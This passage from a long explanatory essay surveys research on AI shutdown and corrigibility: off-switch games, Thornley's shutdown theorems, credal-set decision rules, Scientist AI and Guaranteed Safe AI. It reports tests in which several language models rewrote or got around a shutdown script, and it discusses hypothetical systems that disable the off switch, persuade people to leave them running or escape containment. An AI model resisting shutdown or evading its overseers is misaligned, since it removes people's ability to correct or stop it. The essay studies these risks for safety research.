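Here π′(*U*) is how steeply the chance of permission rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The term with the minus sign is what the robot would lose if people overruled it at random. The other term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's sensitivity to what is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five summary numbers.

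Making a robot doubt its actions more than the evidence warrants can make it defer to people, but can also make it less useful. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10 and switching off 0. The robot's actions are good 95 per cent of the time, but its designers have made it believe the figure is 60 per cent, and the person overseeing it errs 20 per cent of the time. The robot lets the person decide and earns 7.5 on average, when it would have earned 9 by acting. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from.

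### When the system is wrong about what people want

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.6, but the robot believes the probability is 0.99, and the person errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot estimates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it acts, even though acting is really worth 2 and waiting 5.5.

Making this robot wait would not be enough if it could still ignore the answer. After the person says no, its belief that the action is good becomes

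$$\frac{0.99\times0.05}{0.99\times0.05+0.01\times0.95}\approx0.84$$

so it concludes that the person has probably made a mistake. A robot that started at 0.6 would fall to 0.07 and accept the decision.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes how a programming error can produce a system that no instruction can stop. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework from which assistance games developed.) The system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. One system in ten has an error that reverses a sign, so that it counts the −50 as +54. A faulty system therefore expects the risky action to be worth at least 2, more than the safe one, whatever the person wants. It may learn more about the person's wishes from an order to shut down, but it will still take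 the risky action.

In one case out of twenty, the system is faulty and the risky action is disastrous. These cases lower the average payoff by 2.5. The payoff in every other case is at most 2, so the person loses on average, whatever instructions they give.

Engineers can fix this by programming the system to obey a shutdown order regardless of its estimates. The person recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the system starts the risky one. Working systems then score 1 and faulty ones score 0, so the average is 0.9. The fix fails if a faulty system can take a route where the shutdown button does not work.

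Carey also considers rewarding the system for shutting down. If the reward is large, systems that work properly shut down too and produce nothing. Another approach, called utility indifference, gives the system exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. In Carey's simple version, whether this works depends on minor details. The system lets people stop it if avoiding the button takes a little effort, but avoids the button if doing so brings a small benefit, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts.

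According to Carey, a wrong prior would cause the same problems as a wrong reward function "with trivial modification". This is a serious weakness in relying on uncertainty alone, since people most need an off switch when a system has misunderstood what they want. Carey recommends safeguards that depend on one small module engineers can verify, rather than on all of the system's beliefs and goals being right.

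### When asking is costly

The original game also assumes that waiting carries no penalty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results need this assumption. With a perfectly rational person, the robot that is 60 per cent sure of its action waits only if the penalty is less than 4 points, and the robot that is 95 per cent sure waits only if it is less than half a point. The database agent stopped asking above 0.99 for the same reason.

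Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, proved that if asking the person carries any penalty, a system that is certain of that person's wishes never defers, even to someone perfectly rational. They advise anyone who values the off switch not to penalise messages to the system. Developers have a commercial reason to penalise them, because users dislike agents that keep interrupting.

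### When the system knows something the person does not

Garber and colleagues drop the assumption that the person knows everything the system knows. In their file-deletion game, a person wants to delete some files, and an AI assistant has obtained code for the job. The person's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Only the person knows the version and only the assistant knows the type of code. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

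| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so the person agrees. The average payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

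Under the best policy, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for permission only if the code is modern. The person can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so they approve it on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though the person is rational and both want the same thing.

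If the assistant could tell the person which type of code it had, always waiting would be worth 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything the assistant knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. The original game is an example of the first case, because the person knows more.

It would be natural to expect more deference if the person knew more, but a variant of the game has the opposite result. There are now three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

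| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to ask every time. The person agrees on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average of 1. If the person can see the whole number, the assistant does best to run code A without asking and ask only about code B. The person then knows that any request is about code B and can refuse only on version 1.0. This avoids the one disastrous combination and runs the code in all the others, for an average of 4/3, compared with 7/6 for asking every time. The person's extra knowledge makes a request more useful as a signal, but a request signals code B only if the assistant doesn't also ask about code A.

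Garber and colleagues found similar reversals when the assistant knew less or could send a slightly wider range of messages. They argue that the assistant's policy is a concern even though it maximises the payoff it shares with the person, because a payoff function may leave out part of what people care about, including perhaps the ability to stop the system. They constructed the examples to show that such reversals are possible, and leave open how often they would occur in practice.

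### What if the system has finished learning?

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* (corrigibility means accepting correction) gives an extreme version of this objection. A sufficiently advanced system whose goal depends on its programmers' wishes might take the programmers apart to learn everything about them, update its beliefs and then carry on without the programmers.

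Ordinary learning could have the same effect more slowly. A robot might read enough of a person's messages to be 99.9 per cent sure that its action is right. If the stakes are equal either way, it would then defer only to someone who errs less than once in a thousand decisions. Few people are that reliable, so the robot would defer only while it was still learning.

Within the model, a system that has correctly learned what people want does no harm by ignoring them. But people can't easily tell whether a very confident system has learned correctly, since Carey's faulty system would be just as confident.

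Another answer is that the system may never finish learning what people want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a system can remain unsure which of two goals a person has after seeing them take an action that is best under both. Suppose the action is the only best one under the true goal but ties with one other for best under the alternative. If people choose at random between equally good actions, a system that starts at even odds ends up only two-thirds confident in the true goal. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even complete knowledge of what somebody does cannot settle what they want without further assumptions. But remaining doubt is a reason to defer only if the person's next decision would help to resolve it. If the person would say yes under either goal, the system learns nothing by waiting.

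A more durable reason to defer is that people may know things about the world that the system doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew a person's utility function exactly might lack a key fact. For instance, a database owner may remember that somebody switched logging off in March. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, similarly distinguishes confidence in a goal from confidence in one's competence to pursue it. An agent that expects human oversight to correct its errors has a reason to preserve that oversight, but this reason weakens as the agent comes to know more than its overseers.

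Arbital suggests a different kind of agent, one that reasons as though it were incomplete and its makers might need to fix it in ways it cannot foresee. Such an agent would not treat a possible design error as one more probability to average over. Arbital describes this sort of error as hard to formalise. It also warns that a system might reason this way at one level of intelligence and stop at a higher one, which would be difficult to test in advance.

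### Learning what people want from their choices

The off-switch game starts with the robot's beliefs already in place. The signalling-game version by Benavoli and colleagues also models how the robot learns them. In their example, a person first chooses several times between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. From these choices, the system estimates how much the person would like each recipe and how uncertain each estimate is. It can then make a new recipe, keep to the old one or let the person decide. Game theorists call this a signalling game because one party has private information, here the person's tastes, and sends a message that reveals some of it.

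The conclusions match those of the original game. An uncertain system does best to defer to a rational person, and a system with no uncertainty never defers to a person who makes errors. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 error-prone choices. A system that kept only its single best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred. Three methods that tracked uncertainty led to decisions similar to one another, though some were fairly rough approximations. Benavoli and colleagues therefore warn against estimating people's wishes with a neural network that provides only a single prediction. Their proofs assume that the system's starting beliefs are common knowledge, which they consider unlikely in real applications.

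In a later paper, Benavoli and colleagues argue that the usual way of collecting preferences can also make a system less likely to defer. Developers often show people two answers from a language model and require them to pick the better one. Someone comparing a kind answer with a more accurate one may be unable to rank them, and may pick kindness one day and accuracy the next. A system that assumes people can always rank two answers will treat the reversal as an error, although the person has made no mistake. If it concludes that the person is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and is 95 per cent sure of its own action, it no longer waits in the equal-stakes example. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't choose, and having the system learn several utility functions instead of one.

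### Thornley's theorems

An assistance game assumes that the system has no aim except the person's, which developers can't guarantee. The philosopher Elliott Thornley considered agents with preferences of their own. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that such an agent, faced with a button that will switch it off, can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed.

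Suppose the agent values continuing at 10 and being shut down at 4. The chance that the shutdown button is pressed is 50 per cent if the agent leaves it alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press, and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. The expected value is 9.4 for trying to prevent a press, 7 for leaving the button alone and 4.6 for trying to cause a press. If the agent valued shutdown more than continuing, it would try to cause a press. It has no reason to interfere only if it values both outcomes equally.

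Thornley proved this from six assumptions, which are weaker than those needed for a utility function. The agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available. It prefers a higher chance of a better result, and is indifferent to shifts in probability between results it values equally. It plans by predicting its own later choices. It cares about interfering with the button only because of what happens as a result.

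Benavoli and colleagues summarise another of the theorems as showing that an agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of shutting down AI agents, adds that patience can strengthen the incentive to interfere. An agent willing to give up something now for a later gain may also accept a loss to keep the button from being pressed. In the example, it would give up as much as 2.4 points.

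Thorstad's reply begins with a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when its owner tells it to. The natural explanation is that the dog's preference depends on whether its owner has objected. Likewise, an agent could prefer to continue in general but prefer to stop once somebody asks it to.

An agent with such a preference would obey an instruction to shut down, but it might still try to avoid being given one. *Human Control* (2023) separates these two behaviours in a causal influence model, where one decision by the agent affects what instruction the person gives and a later decision is whether to obey it. The model also separates obeying from actually shutting down, since the agent may already have started other programs that keep running.

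### Designing the preference away

Thornley proposes building agents that have no preference about when they shut down. They have preferences only between courses of action of the same length, which Thornley calls POST-agency (for "preferences only between same-length trajectories"). For example, a POST-agent prefers completing three tasks before a noon shutdown to completing two, but has no preference between a noon shutdown and an evening one. It still has none if staying on until evening would let it complete an extra task, whereas an indifferent agent would then try to stay on. The POST-agent's preferences are therefore incomplete, like those of the agent choosing between backup services.

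Clark acknowledges that an agent with incomplete preferences falls outside the argument that an agent is worse off when people can overrule it. But such an agent still needs a rule for choosing between options it cannot rank. Thornley and colleagues have proposed training agents to choose at random between running for different lengths of time. An agent that doesn't care when it stops may also neglect useful precautions, such as recharging its battery. Thorstad argues more generally that the technical solutions developed for the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance.

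The later paper by Benavoli and colleagues proposes giving shutdown instructions strict priority. A finite bonus for obeying them can always be too small. With a bonus of 25, an agent would obey if ignoring the shutdown let it complete one task worth 10, but not if it could complete three, worth 30 in total. An infinite bonus would make every obedient option equally good, so the agent could not tell useful work from useless work.

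Benavoli and colleagues instead have the agent first compare options by whether they follow the person's instruction, and consider the quality of the work only when two options tie. This ordering breaks the continuity axiom. They recommend building it into the system. If the training data leave out whether the person wanted a shutdown, the system can learn only a general preference for shutting down or for staying on.

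They note that strict priorities work badly under uncertainty. A car that put "do not kill" above everything could never drive, because every journey carries some risk. They consider shutdown easier, because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for what follows, as airlines do by having a pilot ready when the autopilot switches off. But an agent might have to choose between options with slightly different chances of receiving a shutdown message, and under a strict priority a difference of one in a billion would outweigh any amount of useful work. The model also takes the person's wish as given. If the agent could influence that wish, obeying would satisfy the top priority whatever the person wanted, so the agent would have a reason to persuade the person to leave it running.

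The opposite approach is to make shutdown the agent's main goal. *The Law of Stop* describes a system that settles for useful work while it is too weak to reach the switch, and shuts itself down once it can escape its containment. However, Thornley's theorem implies that such a system would also try to get people to press the button, and causing trouble might be an effective way to do that.

### Do language models resist being shut down?

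Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) tested thirteen language models in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. Each model worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Some models rewrote or got around the shutdown instruction.

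According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that the shutdown was anything but an interruption. More explicit instructions had a large effect:

| Instruction to the model | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
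| Comply even if it interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Benavoli and colleagues also point out that most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than in the user's message. Developers put the instructions that should take precedence in the system prompt, so those models evidently did not give system-level instructions the strict priority that Benavoli and colleagues recommend.

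Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models that, to comply, they only had to keep asking for the next problem, and the models stopped resisting. They also stopped resisting when told that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. If the models had been trying to survive, that explanation should have made them resist more. Confusion about conflicting instructions better explains most of these results, though it fits Grok 4 less well.

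The experiments hardly test the off-switch game, in which a person who knows whether an action is good decides whether to allow it. In the experiments, a script stops the model after a fixed step, whether or not solving more problems would be good. The game predicts that a system will avoid such an uninformed shutdown if it can. The effect of clearer instructions is consistent with models being unsure what the user wanted, but a model that simply follows the most emphatic instruction would behave the same way.

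The results also could not refute Thornley's theorems, which apply only to agents that meet certain conditions, but the results can help to show whether a model behaves like such an agent. On this one harmless task, most of the thirteen models showed little sign of a stable preference for staying on. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn records of other agent tasks into shutdown tests, so researchers need not rely on maths problems.

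Researchers could test the off-switch game directly by giving an agent a human reviewer and a way to bypass the review. They could tell the agent that the reviewer had been wrong in 2, 10 or 40 per cent of past cases, and separately vary the evidence that the user wanted the action. If the gain from a good action equalled the loss from a bad one, an agent that fitted the model and thought the action was probably good would bypass the review once the reviewer's error rate exceeded its own chance of being wrong. An agent that just obeyed would wait for the review at every error rate, while one set on finishing the task would bypass it even if the reviewer had never been wrong.

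## What can be done when the probabilities themselves are in doubt?

An agent that deletes a table when its belief exceeds 0.99 needs a specific probability to compare with that threshold, but sometimes the evidence doesn't support one. Analysts can then use a set of probabilities instead. This makes it harder to say what the agent should choose, and several of the methods below can make an agent so cautious that it achieves little.

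### What a single probability leaves out

In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) describe an autonomous car whose mass is somewhere between 950 and 1,050 kg. The car also responds slightly differently each time it accelerates. That variation is random, so engineers can describe it with probabilities. But the mass is fixed and unknown, and they have no reason to consider any value in the range more likely than another. If they assume that all the values are equally likely, they add information to the model that they don't have.

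*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) discusses a well-known puzzle. One urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and another contains them in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. A single probability can't explain this preference. Since nothing distinguishes the colours in the second urn, red should have a probability of one half there too, and the bets should be equally attractive.

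A credal set can represent the difference. It is a set of probability distributions that includes all mixtures of its members. When there are only two possibilities, it is a range of probabilities for one of them. The probability of red is exactly 0.5 for the first urn and anywhere from 0 to 1 for the second.

### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Suppose the database agent knows that 85 per cent of tables like this one were unused in one department and 99.9 per cent in another, but does not know which department is the better guide. The probability *p* that the table is unused could then be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.999.

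| Option | Expected utility at *p* = 0.85 | Expected utility at *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | −6.5 | 9.89 |
| Ask first | 7.5 | 8.99 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case rule picks the option with the highest guaranteed expected utility. If *K* is the credal set, the agent chooses the option *f* that maximises

$$\min_{P\in K}\;\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

Here it asks, because asking is worth at least 7.5.

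The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, which keeps every option that is best under at least one probability in the set. Deleting is best when *p* is above 0.99 and asking is best below that, so the rule keeps both. It rejects stopping, which is never best in this range.

Another approach is to limit regret. Asking falls short of the best option by at most 0.9 points, when *p* is 0.999. Deleting falls short by 14 when *p* is 0.85. This rule therefore also selects asking, but the rules disagree in other situations:

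| Rule | *p* from 0.85 to 0.999 | Same range, but the agent cannot ask | *p* from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | Ask | Stop | Stop |
| Best under some *p* | Ask or delete | Stop or delete | Any of the three |
| Smallest possible regret | Ask | Delete | Ask |
| Use the midpoint of the range | Ask | Delete | Ask |

The worst-case rule is the most cautious, and the last column shows that it can be too cautious. It makes an agent with no evidence about the table stop, although asking could lose only 1 point and might gain 9. Limiting regret is more useful there. But when the agent cannot ask, limiting regret makes it delete the table, for an expected loss of up to 6.5 points.

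Levi's rule allows only options that some probability in the set could justify, and leaves the agent to choose among them on other grounds. It is well suited to prediction. For example, an analyst who knows only that an agent's belief lies between 0.85 and 0.999 should expect the agent either to ask or to delete.

Ranges also help when the analyst is unsure about the system. Earlier, a 20 per cent chance that a faulty log had misled the agent gave an expected value of 6.2. If the evidence supports only a range of 5 to 40 per cent, the expected value is between 4.4 and 7.55.

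### Keeping to a plan

The worst-case rule can make an agent abandon its plan. Suppose a third of a server's faults come from the disk. The rest come from the network or the power supply, in unknown proportions, and power faults clear up by themselves. The agent must choose between a disk repair and a network repair.

The network repair lets the server recover from any network or power fault, so its chance of success is two thirds however those faults are split between the two types. The disk repair lets it recover from any disk or power fault, and its chance of success could be as low as one third. The agent therefore plans the network repair.

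The agent then learns that the power supply is fine. The probability of a disk fault is now between one third and 1, and the probability of a network fault is between 0 and two thirds. The disk repair has the better worst case, so the agent switches to it. Yet the choice of repair mattered only if the power supply was fine, and the agent knew this when it made the plan.

An agent that maximises expected utility with a single probability distribution, and updates that distribution by Bayes's rule, does not reverse its plans in this way. Levi's rule allows either repair both before and after the news, so the agent may switch but never has to.

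### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a POMDP in which the system can see the current state. In a robust version, the analyst gives a set of possible values for the probabilities that each action leads to each state. The standard aim is to find the policy π with the best total reward *G* in the worst model *M* from the resulting set of models:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\;\mathbb{E}^{M}_{\pi}[G]$$

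The analyst can imagine an opponent who chooses the probabilities after seeing the policy. In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The first probability can't be lower than 0.6, because the second is at most 0.4 and the two must add up to 1.

Analysts can derive such ranges from data. Suppose 995 of 1,000 similar tables turned out to be unused. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, puts the true rate within 0.043 of the observed rate with 95 per cent confidence. Since *p* could then be as low as 0.952, an agent using the worst-case rule asks. To raise the bottom of the range to 0.99 at the same observed rate, the agent would need data on about 74,000 tables. Badings and colleagues note that this inequality usually gives much wider ranges than necessary. The inequality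 also assumes that the conditions producing the data stay the same.

Efficient methods for solving robust decision processes usually assume that the opponent can set the probabilities separately for each state and action. Under this assumption, the car of unknown mass could be heavy when it brakes and light a moment later in a crosswind, so the resulting policy guards against something that cannot happen. An analyst can require the mass to stay constant, but without separate choices the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

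Most of these methods also assume that the analyst knows which transitions are possible. An analyst can use the ranges to express doubt about how often a backup fails, for example, but they don't help an analyst who never considered that it could fail.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Bayesian learning has a strong guarantee if one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove a version for independent observations from a fixed source. If the agent can list its hypotheses and initially gives the true one a nonzero probability, its belief in that hypothesis almost surely approaches 1 as the data accumulate.

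If the true theory is not among those the agent considers, the agent is misspecified, like the flatterer described earlier, and more data can make it more confident in a false theory. Suppose 90 per cent of tables with empty logs are unused, but the database agent considers only two possible rates, 50 per cent and 99.5 per cent, and starts out thinking them equally likely. After seeing 100 tables, ten of which were needed, it favours 99.5 per cent by nearly 8 million to one. It then deletes without asking, as the overconfident agent did earlier.

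Adding 90 per cent to the list would solve this problem, but a complete list may be impossible to write. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two players, Alice and Bob, who each try to learn the other's strategy from the same class of strategies. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it. If Bob needs such a strategy to do well, Alice faces an opponent who isn't among her hypotheses. An AI system that deals with people and other AI systems is in a similar position. It would also need a model of a world that contains the system itself.

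### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing a response called infra-Bayesianism since 2020. In this approach, a hypothesis does not have to describe the environment completely. It gives a credal set for each action, and the outcome may come from any distribution in that set, which can differ each time. In the example above, the hypothesis that between 85 and 95 per cent of such tables are unused would be true, although it does not give the exact rate. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that predict the results of only one recommended action in each state and leave open the results of the other actions.

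The agent tries to learn which partial hypothesis is true. Kosoy and Pathak measure its success against the best worst-case value that somebody who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. If that value is *V*\*, the agent's regret over *T* rounds with rewards *r*<sub>t</sub> is

$$R_T = T\,V^{*}-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

This standard is less demanding than matching the best action for the actual environment, so an agent can meet it without an exact model.

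Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small infra-Bayesian agent. In one test, the agent chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process resets both probabilities at every step. The agent always plays the second machine, which is guaranteed to pay out at least 40% of the time on average. It does so even if the first machine pays out more often for a long time, since the first machine's probability could fall to 0.3 at any step. A Bayesian agent needs a prior as well as the ranges, and its choice depends on that prior. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that considered every allowed combination equally likely would also choose the second machine.

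Infra-Bayesianism also has an updating rule that prevents the reversal in the server example. When the agent learns that the power supply is fine, it keeps a record of the value it would have obtained from a power fault. Let *n* be the unknown probability of a network fault, so that the probability of a power fault was 2/3 − *n*. The agent values the two repairs at

$$\text{disk: } \tfrac13+\left(\tfrac23-n\right)\qquad\qquad \text{network: } n+\left(\tfrac23-n\right)=\tfrac23$$

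The disk repair could be worth as little as one third, so the agent keeps to the network repair.

Another test by Aryal and colleagues shows both the benefit and the drawback of this caution. One of two machines pays out more often, but in risky worlds it occasionally loses 1,000 points. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that had assumed only 1 per cent were risky suffered a catastrophe in 65 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct figure did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct figure. The Bayesian agent's list of hypotheses included the trap, so these results concern a badly wrong probability more than a missing hypothesis.

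The computing requirements are also a serious limitation. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient learning method for a special case in which the rewards and the constraints on outcomes are linear. Its total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so playing four times as many rounds about halves the average regret per round. They also proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard. The guarantee still requires one of the partial hypotheses to be true. Designers can make this more likely by using vaguer hypotheses, but this weakens the guarantee.

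### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes supervising AI agents with a "Scientist AI" that represents uncertainty explicitly and has no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by how probable each theory is. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate was too high.

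Averaging risk estimates across theories can hide a plausible theory that predicts disaster. The method in the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues instead allows an action only if the highest estimate from any plausible theory is low enough. If one of these theories is correct, the true risk can't be higher than that estimate, even if no one knows which theory it is. The method excludes theories that the data make too improbable, so that an absurd theory can't block an action.

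Suppose the database agent wants to delete a table, and the supervising system has three theories:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that deleting does harm |
|---|---|---|
| The empty log is reliable | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| Logging was off for part of the month | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| A program that runs once a year needs the table | 0.02 | 0.6 |

The average chance of harm is about 2.5 per cent. For the cautious estimate, the system ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. With α at 0.05, it keeps the first two theories and estimates the chance of harm at 10 per cent. With α at 0.009, it keeps all three and estimates 60 per cent.

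Bengio and colleagues proved that if the true theory started with probability *P*(*i*\*), and α is less than δ*P*(*i*\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at every step:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\;\le\;\max_{i\in I^{\alpha}}P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory } i)$$

Here *I*<sup>α</sup> is the set of theories that the system keeps. The observations do not have to be independent. If the true theory started with a probability of 0.2 and the designers want 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so they must use the estimate of 60 per cent. If they block anything with a risk above 5 per cent, they will block the deletion under the cautious estimate, although they would have allowed it under the average.

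Designers do not know the true theory's starting probability, and a system with millions of theories might assign it a probability of one in a million. α would then have to be below 0.00000005 to give the same confidence. With α that low, the system would keep almost any theory that the data had not practically ruled out, and at least one of those would probably predict harm from almost any action.

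Over-caution also appeared when Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent choosing among ten actions, where a reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the episode. With α near zero, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values gave results similar to those from averaging the theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help limit over-caution, but they do not solve the problem.

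Computation is another obstacle, because no system can check every theory. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the probabilities and search for cautious theories. Their 2025 paper acknowledges that researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories in narrow subjects. An agent might also learn to exploit errors in the network's estimates. The proof also requires the true theory to be on the list, although the 2024 paper suggests that partial theories might eventually make this unnecessary. Infra-Bayesianism similarly allows partial hypotheses.

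The proposal changed considerably in 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask whether training could accidentally produce a predictor that hides danger. They would label most training text as something that somebody said, so that the predictor has to explain claims instead of repeating them. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. They then prove a bound that holds throughout training:

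$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

*R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training makes some predictors more likely than others. *C*<sub>bad</sub> measures how much training could increase that share. As an invented example, if one predictor in a million were dangerous and training made such predictors at most 100 times as common, the probability of getting one would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that both quantities should be small, mainly because a predictor would need many coordinated errors to cause a serious disaster, but it does not measure either for a real system.

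One objection is that a capable predictor might still develop hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would then have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions, and that training does not reward this. They accept that the predictor might have beliefs it cannot express in words, so they have not fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The theorem also measures safety by what the data make it reasonable to expect, so an honest predictor may miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system, with independent verification and operational controls around it.

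### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers provide evidence of safety as a proof or a numerical limit on risk. Its approach has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model.

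For the database agent, the specification might require the chance of losing a needed table to be below one in a million. The world model would have to cover the database, its backups, the commands the agent can give and the staff. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. If any employee might need any table at any time, the verifier could not approve a deletion on the grounds that a table looks unused. It could still approve one if a reliable backup existed. This approach is cautious, but it usefully directs the agent to make sure there is a backup before deleting a table.

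The main objection is that the world may be too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model stays safe for *n* steps in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an error probability of one in 1,000 per step, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only 37 per cent. A 99 per cent guarantee requires an error probability of about one in 100,000 per step, and a justification for that figure.

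They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This offers limited reassurance, because a dangerous system needs accurate predictions only for the plan it chooses, whereas the verifier needs a model that covers everything relevant the system might do.

The best defence of using a world model is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit so that people can examine them. Even so, people may not notice what the model leaves out. For example, a valid proof that no database command could destroy a needed table would not have prevented the PocketOS loss.

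Verification also takes a lot of work. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to do much of it, since checking a finished proof is far easier than finding one and a short, trusted program can do the checking. They add that developers can start with simpler problems, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the approach among its research priorities but notes that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build.

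The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, and its plans have changed because AI progressed faster than expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that it cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the project because general-purpose models seemed likely to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the agency moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In the plan, from May 2026, Ammann also considers a timely international agreement to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" less likely than before.

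The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Software is a sensible place to start because its rules are explicit and developers can test the results quickly. Success there would show that AI can make proofs much easier to produce, but it would be weaker evidence that anyone can model people, companies or an unfamiliar environment well enough for a proof to be useful. The plan also includes research on models that combine ordinary probabilities with uncertainty that nobody can quantify. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

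## When would a system with aims of its own act against its operators?

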